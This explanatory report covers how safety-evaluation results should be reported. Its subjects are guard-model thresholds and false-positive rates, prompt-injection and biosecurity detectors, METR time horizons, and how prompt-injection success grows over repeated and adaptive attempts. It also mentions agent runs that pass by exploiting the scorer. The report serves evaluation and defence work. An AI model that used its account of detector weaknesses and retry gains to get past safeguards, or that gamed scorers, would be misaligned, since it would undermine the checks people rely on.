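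Publishing a single number doesn't stop a maker from trying many thresholds in private and reporting only the best result, and readers can't tell when this has happened. With the whole curve, readers can at least see how much performance changes on either side of the chosen threshold, but preventing a flattering choice requires fixing the rule for choosing the threshold before the test.

Meta leaves rival models out of the Llama Guard 4 card because they follow different safety policies, so a verdict that is wrong under one policy may be correct under another. Performance curves have the same problem as single figures, since both are calculated from the same labels. This is a reason to publish the policy behind the labels along with the results.

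### Recall at a preset false positive rate

A figure such as "recall of 40% at a false positive rate of 1%" meets most of these demands. It is one number, it describes an operating point that a company might use, and the maker can't improve it by shifting the threshold. A regulator could require it as a minimum. Other fields already report results this way. Chegini and colleagues point to research on attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Some of those attacks scored well on average accuracy but identified nobody at a realistic false positive rate, and researchers now commonly report recall at very low false positive rates.

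The choice of false positive rate can affect which version of a model performs better. Lynx-8B has higher recall without reasoning at a rate of 1% but with reasoning at 5%. Even 1% may be far too high for a large service, since it would block 10,000 of every million harmless messages. Makers can therefore report recall at several preset rates, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, which approximates a curve but still fits in one row of a table.

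The documentation also has to identify the harmless messages behind the figure, because the same threshold flags different shares of different sets of messages. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On real messages from ToxicChat, one detector then wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was protecting. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one pool of ordinary chat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another that had passed through the same filters.

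A sound procedure sets the threshold on one sample of harmless material and measures the false positive rate on another. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) does this for a classifier that checks the replies of AI agents. It sets the threshold to allow at most three false alarms on 192 legitimate replies, counts false alarms on another 192, and reports the results alongside those at the usual threshold of 0.5. Samples of this size can support a false positive limit of about 2% but provide little information about a limit of 0.1%.

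For a guard model that users can download, the most useful card would therefore give the default threshold with its recall and false positive rate, recall at a few preset false positive rates, and a file with the score and label of every test item. The file takes the maker almost no effort to produce, and anyone can use it to compute a curve or an expected loss. If the test items are too dangerous to publish, the maker can release the scores and labels without the text. For a hosted service that returns only a verdict, the maker can publish one operating point and should explain how it chose it.

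### ROC or precision-recall curves when harm is rare

Chegini and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends precision-recall curves when harmless items far outnumber harmful ones, because ROC curves can then look deceptively good. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful and a tool has a recall of 60%. At a false positive rate of 1%, 5.7% of the messages it flags are harmful. At 2%, only 2.9% are, so moderators read about twice as many messages for each harmful one they find. On an ordinary ROC plot, the two points look almost identical because they are only a hundredth of the plot's width apart. On a precision-recall plot, the second is about half as high as the first, though both are close to the bottom.

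The opposing argument is that a precision-recall curve applies to only one base rate, usually an artificial one. Random scoring always gives an AUROC of about 0.5, but its AUPRC equals the share of harmful items in the test set. In Jing and colleagues' results, the guard model VLGuard-13B ranked inputs no better than chance on three test sets, with an AUROC of 0.505 on each, yet its AUPRC was 0.76 on the first, 0.33 on the second and 0.59 on the third. A reader who saw only the 0.76 might have thought the model was a passable detector.

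The same effect complicates a main finding of the Southeast Asian benchmark. Tasawong and colleagues report that AUPRC for English prompts drops by 36 points on the part of the benchmark that requires knowledge of local taboos, and they attribute this to the models' poor cultural understanding. But annotators also rated many items in that part as sensitive rather than clearly safe or harmful. For prompts, the researchers counted sensitive items as safe, which reduces the share of harmful items and so lowers AUPRC even if the model is equally good. For answers, they counted sensitive items as harmful, and AUPRC dropped by only 21 points. The models may well lack cultural knowledge, but AUPRC alone can't show how much of the drop comes from that.

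Switching between ROC and precision-recall curves doesn't change which of two tools is better at a given recall, because at the same base rate the tool with fewer false positives also has higher precision. A tool that is ahead everywhere on one plot is therefore ahead everywhere on the other. The choice does affect what a reader can see and the areas under the curves, which weight the operating points differently. Chegini and colleagues drew their ROC curves with a logarithmic axis for the false positive rate, so the step from 0.1% to 1% takes up as much room as the step from 10% to 100%. This makes the strict settings visible without tying the plot to a base rate. A maker who knows where the tool will be used can add the precision to expect there, and one who reports AUPRC should print the share of harmful items next to it.

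## Prompt-injection and biosecurity detectors: how reliable a reported operating point is

Recall at a preset false positive rate is more useful to a buyer than accuracy, but the preset rate is itself an estimate. It may be based on only a few harmless items, or hold only for the data the makers used to set the threshold. Recent work on prompt-injection detectors and biosecurity sequence screening gives enough detail to check for both problems. Prompt-injection detectors try to catch instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, before the text reaches the model. Biosecurity screening tools check DNA or protein sequences for ones that could cause serious harm, usually before a company synthesises them.

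### Four false alarms in 362 records

*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software from the Vellore Institute of Technology in India that checks AI-generated plans for editing human genomes. One check uses a classifier to screen the protein that an edit would introduce. The researchers tested this classifier on 482 safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 harmless proteins, and report a recall of 72% at a false positive rate of about 1%.

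With 362 harmless records, each false alarm adds 0.28 percentage points to the false-alarm rate, so a rate of exactly 1% is impossible. Three false alarms give 0.83% and four give 1.10%. The researchers used the operating point with four, said so, and also reported the recall at three, which is 71%.

The 95% confidence interval for 4 in 362 runs from about 0.3% to 2.8%. At those rates, a service that screened a million harmless sequences could raise about 3,000 to 28,000 false alarms. The researchers set the threshold so that four harmless records scored above it. Any other scorer would have given the same 1.10%, so the figure is not evidence of the classifier's quality. The interval is still useful because it also describes how far from 1.10% the false-alarm rate at such a threshold is likely to be on new records of the same kind.

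This uncertainty also affects recall. If the threshold were certain and the 482 toxins were independent of one another, the interval around 72% would run from 68% to 76%. Ali and colleagues give 43% to 89%. Their interval is presumably wider because replacing a few harmless records with others would have moved the threshold, and because many of the proteins are closely related.

The same data also supply the best argument for AUROC. Ali and colleagues tested whether their classifier recognised toxic function or only the mix of amino acids in a protein. A version trained to ignore the mix had an AUROC 0.054 higher than a classifier given only the mix, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.099. At the 1.10% operating point, its recall was 54% against the other's 56%, with an interval from 2% to 91%, so the researchers claimed no advantage there. AUROC uses every pair of harmful and harmless records,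 while a strict operating point depends on the few harmless records with the highest scores. Makers who need a strict operating point therefore have to collect many more harmless records than they would for AUROC.

### How many harmless items a claim needs

If a tool raises no false alarms in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound p on its false positive rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is roughly 3/n. No false alarms in 100 trials is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%. Even a threshold above the scores of all 362 harmless proteins would only have supported a claim that the rate was below about 0.8%.

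| False alarms observed | Harmless items needed to show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 4 | 910 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

To support a claim that a tool's false-alarm rate is at most 0.1%, a test needs at least 3,000 harmless items, and 3,000 is enough only if none of them raises a false alarm. A tool with a true rate of 0.05% would still raise at least one in 3,000 trials about 78% of the time, so in practice the test needs more items.

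The items also have to be independent. BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate editing plans, which gives an upper bound of 1.03% on its false-refusal rate. But the plans came from only three templates, and 280 of them differed only in the name of the gene. If each template counts as one trial, the upper bound is 63%. Ali and colleagues report both figures, which is unusual and helpful. A prompt-injection benchmark made of paraphrases has the same weakness, and few readers could detect it from the item count.

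Mislabelled items also limit how low a false positive rate a benchmark can reliably measure. Shire and Kim (2026) audited 200 of the 1,472 difficult harmless prompts in their benchmark, *PIDS-Bench*, and found three that were not clearly harmless. This 1.5% error rate hardly matters when some detectors flag a third of these prompts, but it is too high to support a claimed false positive rate of 0.1%, because even a perfect detector could appear to have a rate of 1.5%.

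### The same threshold on other data

A false positive rate measured on a large sample is reliable only for data of the same kind. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate Gate, a detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. They work at Constellation Network, which evidently makes Gate. They set one threshold for a pooled false positive rate of 1% and apply it to every benchmark, which is clearly better than tuning the threshold for each.

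At that threshold, Gate flags 2.7% of NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, and 1.4% of 971 harmless prompts from WildGuard. The NotInject rate is based on about nine false alarms and has an interval of 1.2% to 5.0%, so the true rate there is probably above 1%. The WildGuard rate could be above 1% by chance. Because the pooled rate is an average, lower rates on other benchmarks must offset these.

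Goehausen and Sousa also define a measure of how well a threshold transfers. For each benchmark s, they find the threshold θₛ that would give the target false positive rate on that benchmark alone. With θ for the shared threshold,

spread = standard deviation of (θₛ − θ) across benchmarks.

If the shared threshold θ is 0.70 and three benchmarks need 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, the spread (the standard deviation of their differences from θ) is about 0.08. The paper charts the individual thresholds but does not state the spread in the text. The measure has two weaknesses. First, subtracting the same θ from every value leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so if three new customers all needed 0.90, the spread would be zero even though 0.70 was wrong for each of them. Second, the spread does not measure the effect on error rates. A gap between 0.70 and 0.80 may make no difference if few prompts score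 in that range, or triple the false alarms if many do. The false positive rate on each benchmark at the shared threshold is easier to interpret and needs no extra data.

Thresholds can vary widely even when the data and the method stay the same. In five rounds of cross-validation, the threshold with the highest F1 for Gate ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, which Goehausen and Sousa describe as tight clustering, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times with different random seeds and obtained best thresholds from 0.01 to 0.904, with almost identical F1. A threshold is therefore meaningful only for the exact trained model it was chosen for, and F1 is a poor guide for choosing it. Moving Gate from a threshold of 0.5 to the stricter setting lowered its F1 only from 98.7% to 97.4%, but cut its false positive rate from 4.2% to 1.0%.

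The largest shifts occur between curated prompts and real traffic. *Beyond AUROC*, a University at Albany study, set each threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on 200 curated instructions. On real messages from ToxicChat, the rate for one detector guarding Llama 2 rose to 23.6%, more than the small sample is likely to explain, since chance alone would rarely push it above about 9%. At that threshold, the detector caught 96.5% of attacks, averaged over 12 families of jailbreak. Resetting the threshold on real messages to bring the false positive rate back to about 5% reduced this to 57.0%, so a reported "96.5% recall at a 5% false positive rate" would not have held on real traffic.

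Small errors in the false positive rate can correspond to large differences in recall. For one jailbreak family, the same detector's recall rose from 11% to 100% as its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6% (from 27 to 38 of 500 harmless messages). The 95% interval for 27 in 500 is 3.6% to 7.8%, which includes both rates.

Advertised error rates may also fail to hold on different data. According to Goehausen and Sousa, the security company Lakera advertises a false positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2% for its detector, Lakera Guard, based on Lakera's own benchmark with the tool calibrated for each customer. Outside researchers measured 12.4% on NotInject and 17.4% on the WildGuard prompts. Goehausen and Sousa compete with Lakera, and the outside tests may have used an older version, but a new customer still cannot safely assume the advertised rate.

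### When a new threshold isn't enough

A customer with labelled data can choose a new threshold to restore the intended false positive rate, but recall may still fall sharply. Akinrele and Gowda, at the University of Nottingham, trained several detectors and tested them on four sets of prompts. They also tested the scanner in the security toolkit LLM Guard, which uses a classifier made by Protect AI. The table gives recall for their DeBERTa classifier at three false positive rates and for the LLM Guard scanner at one rate. Each figure comes from the ROC curve for its test set, so it assumes the threshold has been reset for that data.

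| Test set | DeBERTa at 1% | At 5% | At 10% | LLM Guard at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 74% | 94% | 97% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 35% | 60% | 64% | 0.3% |
| A larger public injection benchmark | 10% | 29% | 45% | 33% |

LLM Guard caught about one attack in 339 on the third set, but more than DeBERTa on the fourth, so a single recall figure at a 5% false-alarm rate would misrepresent both tools. The test set in the first row has only 40 harmless prompts, so the lowest false-alarm rate above zero is 2.5%, and the figure in the 1% column depends on either no false alarms or interpolation. The 60% in the third row is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 37 points.

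Sometimes no threshold is acceptable. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts about security from public sources and looked for a setting that kept F1 at 0.95 or more on ordinary test data while flagging at most 10% of the harmless prompts. None of their three trained detectors had such a setting. The best of them flagged 22.6% on average at its most favourable setting. These prompts are a stress test and don't represent everyday traffic, but a company that serves security professionals would see many like them. A published threshold is less useful to such a company than published results on this kind of prompt.

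### Tools that answer only yes or no

Some detectors return a verdict without a score. Shire and Kim list two Meta models, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, as models for which they had no score to test at other thresholds. Unless users can recover a score from such a model's output probabilities, they can plot only one point of its ROC curve.

AUROC is an unfair way to compare a tool that returns only verdicts with one that returns scores. The verdict-only tool has a single point on the ROC plot, and joining it to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area of (1 + recall − false positive rate) / 2. The guard model that scored ten messages had an AUROC of 0.83. If it returned only its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 33%, the area would be 0.71. It would perform just as well at that threshold, but users couldn't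 choose a different one.

A fair comparison between a yes-or-no tool and one that outputs scores runs both on the same items, sets the scored tool's threshold to allow as many false alarms as the yes-or-no tool raised, and then compares recall. Ali and colleagues compared their classifier in this way with five language models asked to judge proteins. DeepSeek-v4-flash flagged 12 of 100 harmless proteins and 54 of 100 toxins. With 12 false alarms on the same records, the classifier caught all 100 toxins. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on 1,556 records from the same benchmark, and the result applies only near a false positive rate of 12%. The other four language models each raised one false alarm or none, too few to estimate the false positive rate at which to compare them with the classifier.

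Choosing the scored tool's threshold on the test items also gives that tool a slight advantage, as Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge. Testers should therefore match the rates on one half of the items and compare recall on the other.

Refusals complicate the count because two of the three Anthropic Claude models that were asked to judge all 844 proteins often declined to answer. They declined much more often for toxins than for harmless proteins.

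| Model | Recall / false positive rate, refusals left out | Refusals counted as flags |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.1% / 1.5% (452 records) | 83.0% / 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.4% / 0% (309 records) | 83.2% / 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% / 0.3% (844 records) | 0% / 0.3% |

Leaving refusals out removes most of the toxins from the test. A refusal should count as a flag if the finished system then blocks the sequence, and as a pass if it lets the sequence through. In the second case, Opus would catch only about 7% of the toxins. At the 8.0% false positive rate in the right-hand column, the researchers' classifier caught 98.8%, compared with 83.0% for Opus.

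Goehausen and Sousa also match false positive rates, but less consistently. On one benchmark, at a false positive rate of 0.7% for both tools, Gate has an F1 of 88.7% and Lakera Guard has 82.3%. On three others, nobody had published Lakera's false positive rate, so Goehausen and Sousa assumed 1% for Gate, and those rows are not matched comparisons. For the remaining competitors, their table shows a matched result only where resetting the threshold improved Gate's score, when it should show all the matched results or none.

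### What medicine and biometrics already require

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have faced most of these problems for decades. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, dates from 2003, and its 2015 revision has 30 items. Under STARD, authors should report how they recruited patients, how they chose the sample size, and whether they fixed the cut-off in advance or chose it from the data. They should also report whether the people reading the test knew the true diagnosis, how they handled missing and unclear results, and the two-by-two table with confidence intervals. A flow diagram shows how many patients dropped out at each stage.

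ISO/IEC 19795-1 is the standard for testing biometric tools such as fingerprint and face recognition. Testers commonly plot a detection error trade-off curve, which shows the rate of wrongly rejected users against the rate of wrongly accepted impostors. It contains the same information as an ROC curve, but its stretched axes make very low error rates readable. Testers separately report how often the system failed to capture a usable image. They also use the 3/n rule and a "rule of 30", under which 30 observed errors give 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the observed rate. Measuring a false positive rate near 0.1% with that precision requires about 30,000 harmless items.

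Nearly all of this applies to false alarms. Harmless users aren't trying to fool the detector, so a random sample of last month's messages is a reasonable guide to next month's, just as a consecutive series of patients at a clinic is a reasonable guide to later patients. The STARD flow diagram would have a box for refusals, and the biometric failure rate is a close equivalent. The item on cut-offs would make clear that the 1% in both *BioFirewall* and *GATE AI* was a target the researchers set.

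Recall carries over much less well, because attackers can read a detector's documentation and test their prompts against the detector. A confidence interval for recall accounts for sampling error among known attacks but doesn't cover new ones. BioFirewall's monitor for attacks spread over several requests caught 120 of 120, which gives a lower bound of 97.5% on recall, but the researchers had built those attacks to exercise the monitor's own mechanisms. *Beyond AUROC* and *PIDS-Bench* also tested only fixed attacks, and both state this limitation.

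Biometrics is the better model because biometric systems also face attackers. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers attempts to deceive a sensor with objects such as masks or photographs, and testers report the error rate for each type of object. An equivalent report for a prompt-injection detector would give recall for each family of attack, the date of the test, and whether the attackers could query the detector. A maker may reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, such as which prompts got through. Error counts and intervals reveal much less, and buyers need them to judge the tool.

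### The minimum record for an operating point

The record below combines these requirements, with entries for the protein classifier of Ali and colleagues.

| Entry | Protein classifier in *BioFirewall* |
|---|---|
| Exact tool tested, and whether users receive it | A benchmark classifier; the released software uses a simpler one |
| Threshold, rule for choosing it and data used | 0.940608; nearest possible rate to 1%; chosen on the test records |
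| Harmless items: number, source and independence | 362 proteins, many of them related |
| False alarms, with interval | 4 (0.3% to 2.8%, or wider because of the related proteins) |
| Harmful items: number and type | 482 safe stand-ins for toxins |
| Harmful items caught, with interval | 347, or 72% (43% to 89%) |
| Refusals, failures and missing results | None for the classifier; many for the language models |
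| False positive rate on other data, threshold unchanged | Not given |
| Attackers | Fixed set of sequences; nobody adapted to the classifier |
| Scores or files for recalculation | Numerical representations, labels and code, without the sequences |

The first entry is easy to overlook. The 72% does not describe the classifier in the released software, and Goehausen and Sousa likewise note that Constellation's deployed model was trained further on internal data. The last entry shows that dangerous material can stay secret without preventing checks, since others can recalculate the 72% from the released files. Only measuring the rate on other data requires a new experiment, and a few thousand harmless items from an intended user's own traffic would be enough to support a claim of 1%.

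## Time horizons and repeated attacks: success rates as curves

Just as a detector's recall depends on its threshold, other safety results depend on task length or the number of tries an attacker gets. A single success rate doesn't show how the result changes with these variables.

METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own. Task length is the time a human expert needs; a model is typically several times faster when it succeeds. METR's headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR prioritizes measurements that inform assessments of the risks from autonomous AI.

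### Tasks, timings and the fitted curve

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The version described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To find each task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

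*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks lack usable timings, and for these METR uses an expert's figure. Timings are scarcest for the longest tasks, and METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Each model attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, within a limit on time and on tokens. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by exploiting the scorer. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the human time and p for the chance of success,

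log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

At the horizon h, p is one half, so log₂ h = α / β. The same curve can be written as

p / (1 − p) = (t / h)^(−b), where b = β / ln 2.

Doubling the length of a task therefore divides the odds of success by 2 to the power b.

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can refit the curves under other assumptions. They can't repeat the whole measurement, because some tasks are private.

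Time-horizon estimates have become less certain as models have improved. METR estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the best models solve most of it. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

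### Other reliability levels

Two models with the same 50% horizon can have different horizons at every other success rate. In the example below, both models have a 50% horizon of eight hours, but one model's success rate falls faster than the other's as tasks get longer.

| Chance of success | Task length if b = 1 | Task length if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 minutes | 41 seconds |
| 80% | 2 hours | 1.1 hours |
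| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 20% | 32 hours | 58 hours |

A company that wants to hand over work without checking it should prefer the first model. Someone assessing whether a model could carry out a long, dangerous project might worry more about the second, because a 20% chance of success may be enough if one success does the damage.

Real figures show similar gaps. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports from METR's results that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which imply a b of about 0.8. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, but o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

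That change of leader may be noise. METR has also tried fitting one β to all models, and Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared β predicted held-out results better than separate values on 11 of 12 measures. If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both rank the models the same way. The 80% figure is still useful to readers who might otherwise take "eight hours" as a promise, but small differences in β between models aren't very reliable.

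METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. For example, if faulty scoring made 2% of the short tasks impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons do.

### Why 50% isn't a coin flip

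A 50% success rate could mean that a model solves half the tasks every time, or that it solves every task half the time. METR's results fall between the two. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian also found that outcomes tended to repeat across METR's data. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way, compared with about 60% if the fitted curve were right and the runs independent.

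In March 2026, researchers at Princeton CITP asked NIST to treat this distinction as a basic part of reporting. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* recommends running each task several times and publishing the variance for each task alongside average accuracy. For example, two hypothetical agents could both have 70% accuracy, with one failing the same 30% of tasks on every run and the other failing a different 30% each time. Developers can work around the first agent's failures but not the second's.

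| Measure | Solves the same 70 of 100 tasks every time | Solves each task 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one run | 70% | 70% |
| Success on all of five runs | 70% | 17% |
| Success on at least one of five runs | 70% | 99.8% |

People who depend on an agent need to know how often it succeeds in all five runs, while people worried about the harm it might do need to know how often it succeeds in at least one, because someone who can retry a harmful task needs only one success.

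The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that errors in answer keys distort reliability measures more than accuracy, especially measures of how well an agent predicts its own failures. Consistency is meaningless on its own, since an agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent.

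### Disputes over what the horizon measures

Some criticisms concern the human completion times. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it is often an estimate or based on only a few people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because counting only successful attempts underestimates the difficulty of tasks that some experts fail.

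Errors in task length weaken the measured relation between length and success, so the fitted curve is flatter than the true one. METR (2026) estimates that correcting for this could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60% or an increase anywhere from zero to 50%. With the central estimates, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours would move to 8.4 and 2.4 hours. Timing errors would then account for part of the original gap between the two horizons.

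Nguyen and Fithian question the formula's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They estimated the shape of this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better than the formula did on all 12 measures, and the largest corrections were for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They propose plotting each model's chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, which would show the flat stretch that a chart of 50% horizons hides.

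The larger dispute is about the tasks. METR rejects the idea that its chart shows AI may soon replace much of the human workforce, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people share it to suggest this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that software can't score. The human times also come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the grading is holistic instead of automatic.

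Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the horizons from an index of other benchmarks, so the ratios don't directly test METR's measurements, and some of the gap could be estimation error. A factor of 33 is compatible with METR's position, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. It is much harder to reconcile with forecasts that treat the benchmark horizon as the length of real projects AI can finish.

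METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), responds to some of this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes new tasks that are far longer and others that require judgement. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities still kept improving exponentially. An average over both kinds of task would hide this contrast, so success on judgement tasks should be reported separately.

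### One number for following a trend

The best argument for the 50% horizon is that many of its errors cancel out in measurements of growth. If every human time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles too, but the time it takes horizons to double stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, long tasks would look too short relative to the others, and the doubling time would be wrong as well. This possible bias remains untested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it.

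Besides horizons, Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis estimates a general ability score for each model from its results on all the tasks. When rescaled, these scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons, so the existing chart may track ability well even where its values in minutes are wrong.

The trend is more sensitive to the choice of tasks and starting date. METR published doubling times for both its old suite of 170 tasks and its new one, and readers can calculate the yearly growth from these.

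| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Old | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | Old | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| From 2023 | New | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | Old | 109 days | 10 times |
| From 2024 | New | 89 days | 17 times |

METR's new task suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed its harness, but it ran some models in both the old and new versions and found that the harness accounted for little of the change in estimates. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, researchers who relied on it had no such comparison.

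### Success over repeated attempts

For attacks, the curve runs over the number of attempts. Suppose a benchmark contains many prompt-injection scenarios, and the attack in scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each independent try. The share of scenarios that give way at least once in k tries is

S(k) = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k over all scenarios.

Systems with the same single-attempt success rate can have very different curves. The four invented systems below all have an attack success rate of 1% on the first try.

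| System | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario gives way 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| Half give way 2% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| A tenth give way 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in 100 always gives way, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The developer of the last system should find and fix the weak scenarios. The first system has none, so limiting the number of tries would help more.

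From the average single-attempt success rate p alone, a reader can infer only that S(k), the success rate after k tries, lies between p and 1 − (1 − p)^k. S(k) reaches the upper limit when all scenarios are equally weak. This limit assumes that tries are independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure can exceed it.

### Attempts in developers' reports

Anthropic's November 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 gives prompt-injection success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%. Some scenarios were evidently much more resistant than others, which could not be inferred from the 4.7% alone.

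OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5 also includes a Gray Swan test, in which attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time within ten attempts. This figure may not be comparable to Anthropic's 33.6%, because the two tests took place months apart and may have used different scenarios and attacks. A comparison is more reliable when one tester runs several models on the same material with the same number of attempts.

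An "attempt" may also be a repeat of the same text, a new text from a fixed collection, or another round by an attacker who adapts to the model's answers. Anthropic's report also includes tests of up to 200 attempts by an adaptive attacker, with and without extra safeguards. A rate at 200 adaptive attempts doesn't belong on the same curve as a rate at 100 attempts from a fixed collection. The rate also depends on the denominator, since the share of attempts that succeed is much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one does. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over attempts.

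The number of attempts is only a rough measure of effort. A hundred automated attempts may cost less than one by a skilled person, so a report should also state the attacker's budget in money, computing or working time. Time horizons also depend on budget, since a model that runs out of tokens before finishing a task fails partly because of the limit. METR checks whether each model had a sufficient budget, and makers of similar tests could publish success rates at two or three budgets, or at least the share of runs that hit the limit.

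### The cost of a full curve

METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks, partly because people have to review suspicious runs. Testing 500 attack scenarios 100 times each would take 50,000 runs, and a developer would have to repeat them for every new model.

The most efficient evaluation design depends on its purpose. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, six runs of one task provide only as much information about the average as 1.4 runs on different tasks. For tracking a trend, adding tasks is therefore a better use of the budget than repeating them. But only repeated runs of the same task can show whether failures are predictable or whether an attacker gains by trying again.

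Once a tester has made the repeated runs, the rest of the curve costs nothing. If c of n independent tries at a scenario succeeded, the chance of at least one success in a random selection of k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 successes in 100 tries, the estimate for ten tries is 19%. A table of c and n for each scenario therefore lets readers compute the result for any number of attempts up to n, and developers can publish it without revealing the attacks. They can't use this shortcut for adaptive attackers, whose tries depend on one another. For those, they have to record the attempt on which each scenario first gave way.

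The data are much weaker evidence about attempts beyond n. By the 3/n rule, a scenario that withstood 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 3% per attempt, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

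## STREAM: a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations

The number of attempts is one of many settings readers need to know to interpret a safety result. They need these details most when they can't repeat the test, as with tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Developers often write these tests themselves and publish little about them, so most outsiders have only the model report, the document a developer publishes with a new model.

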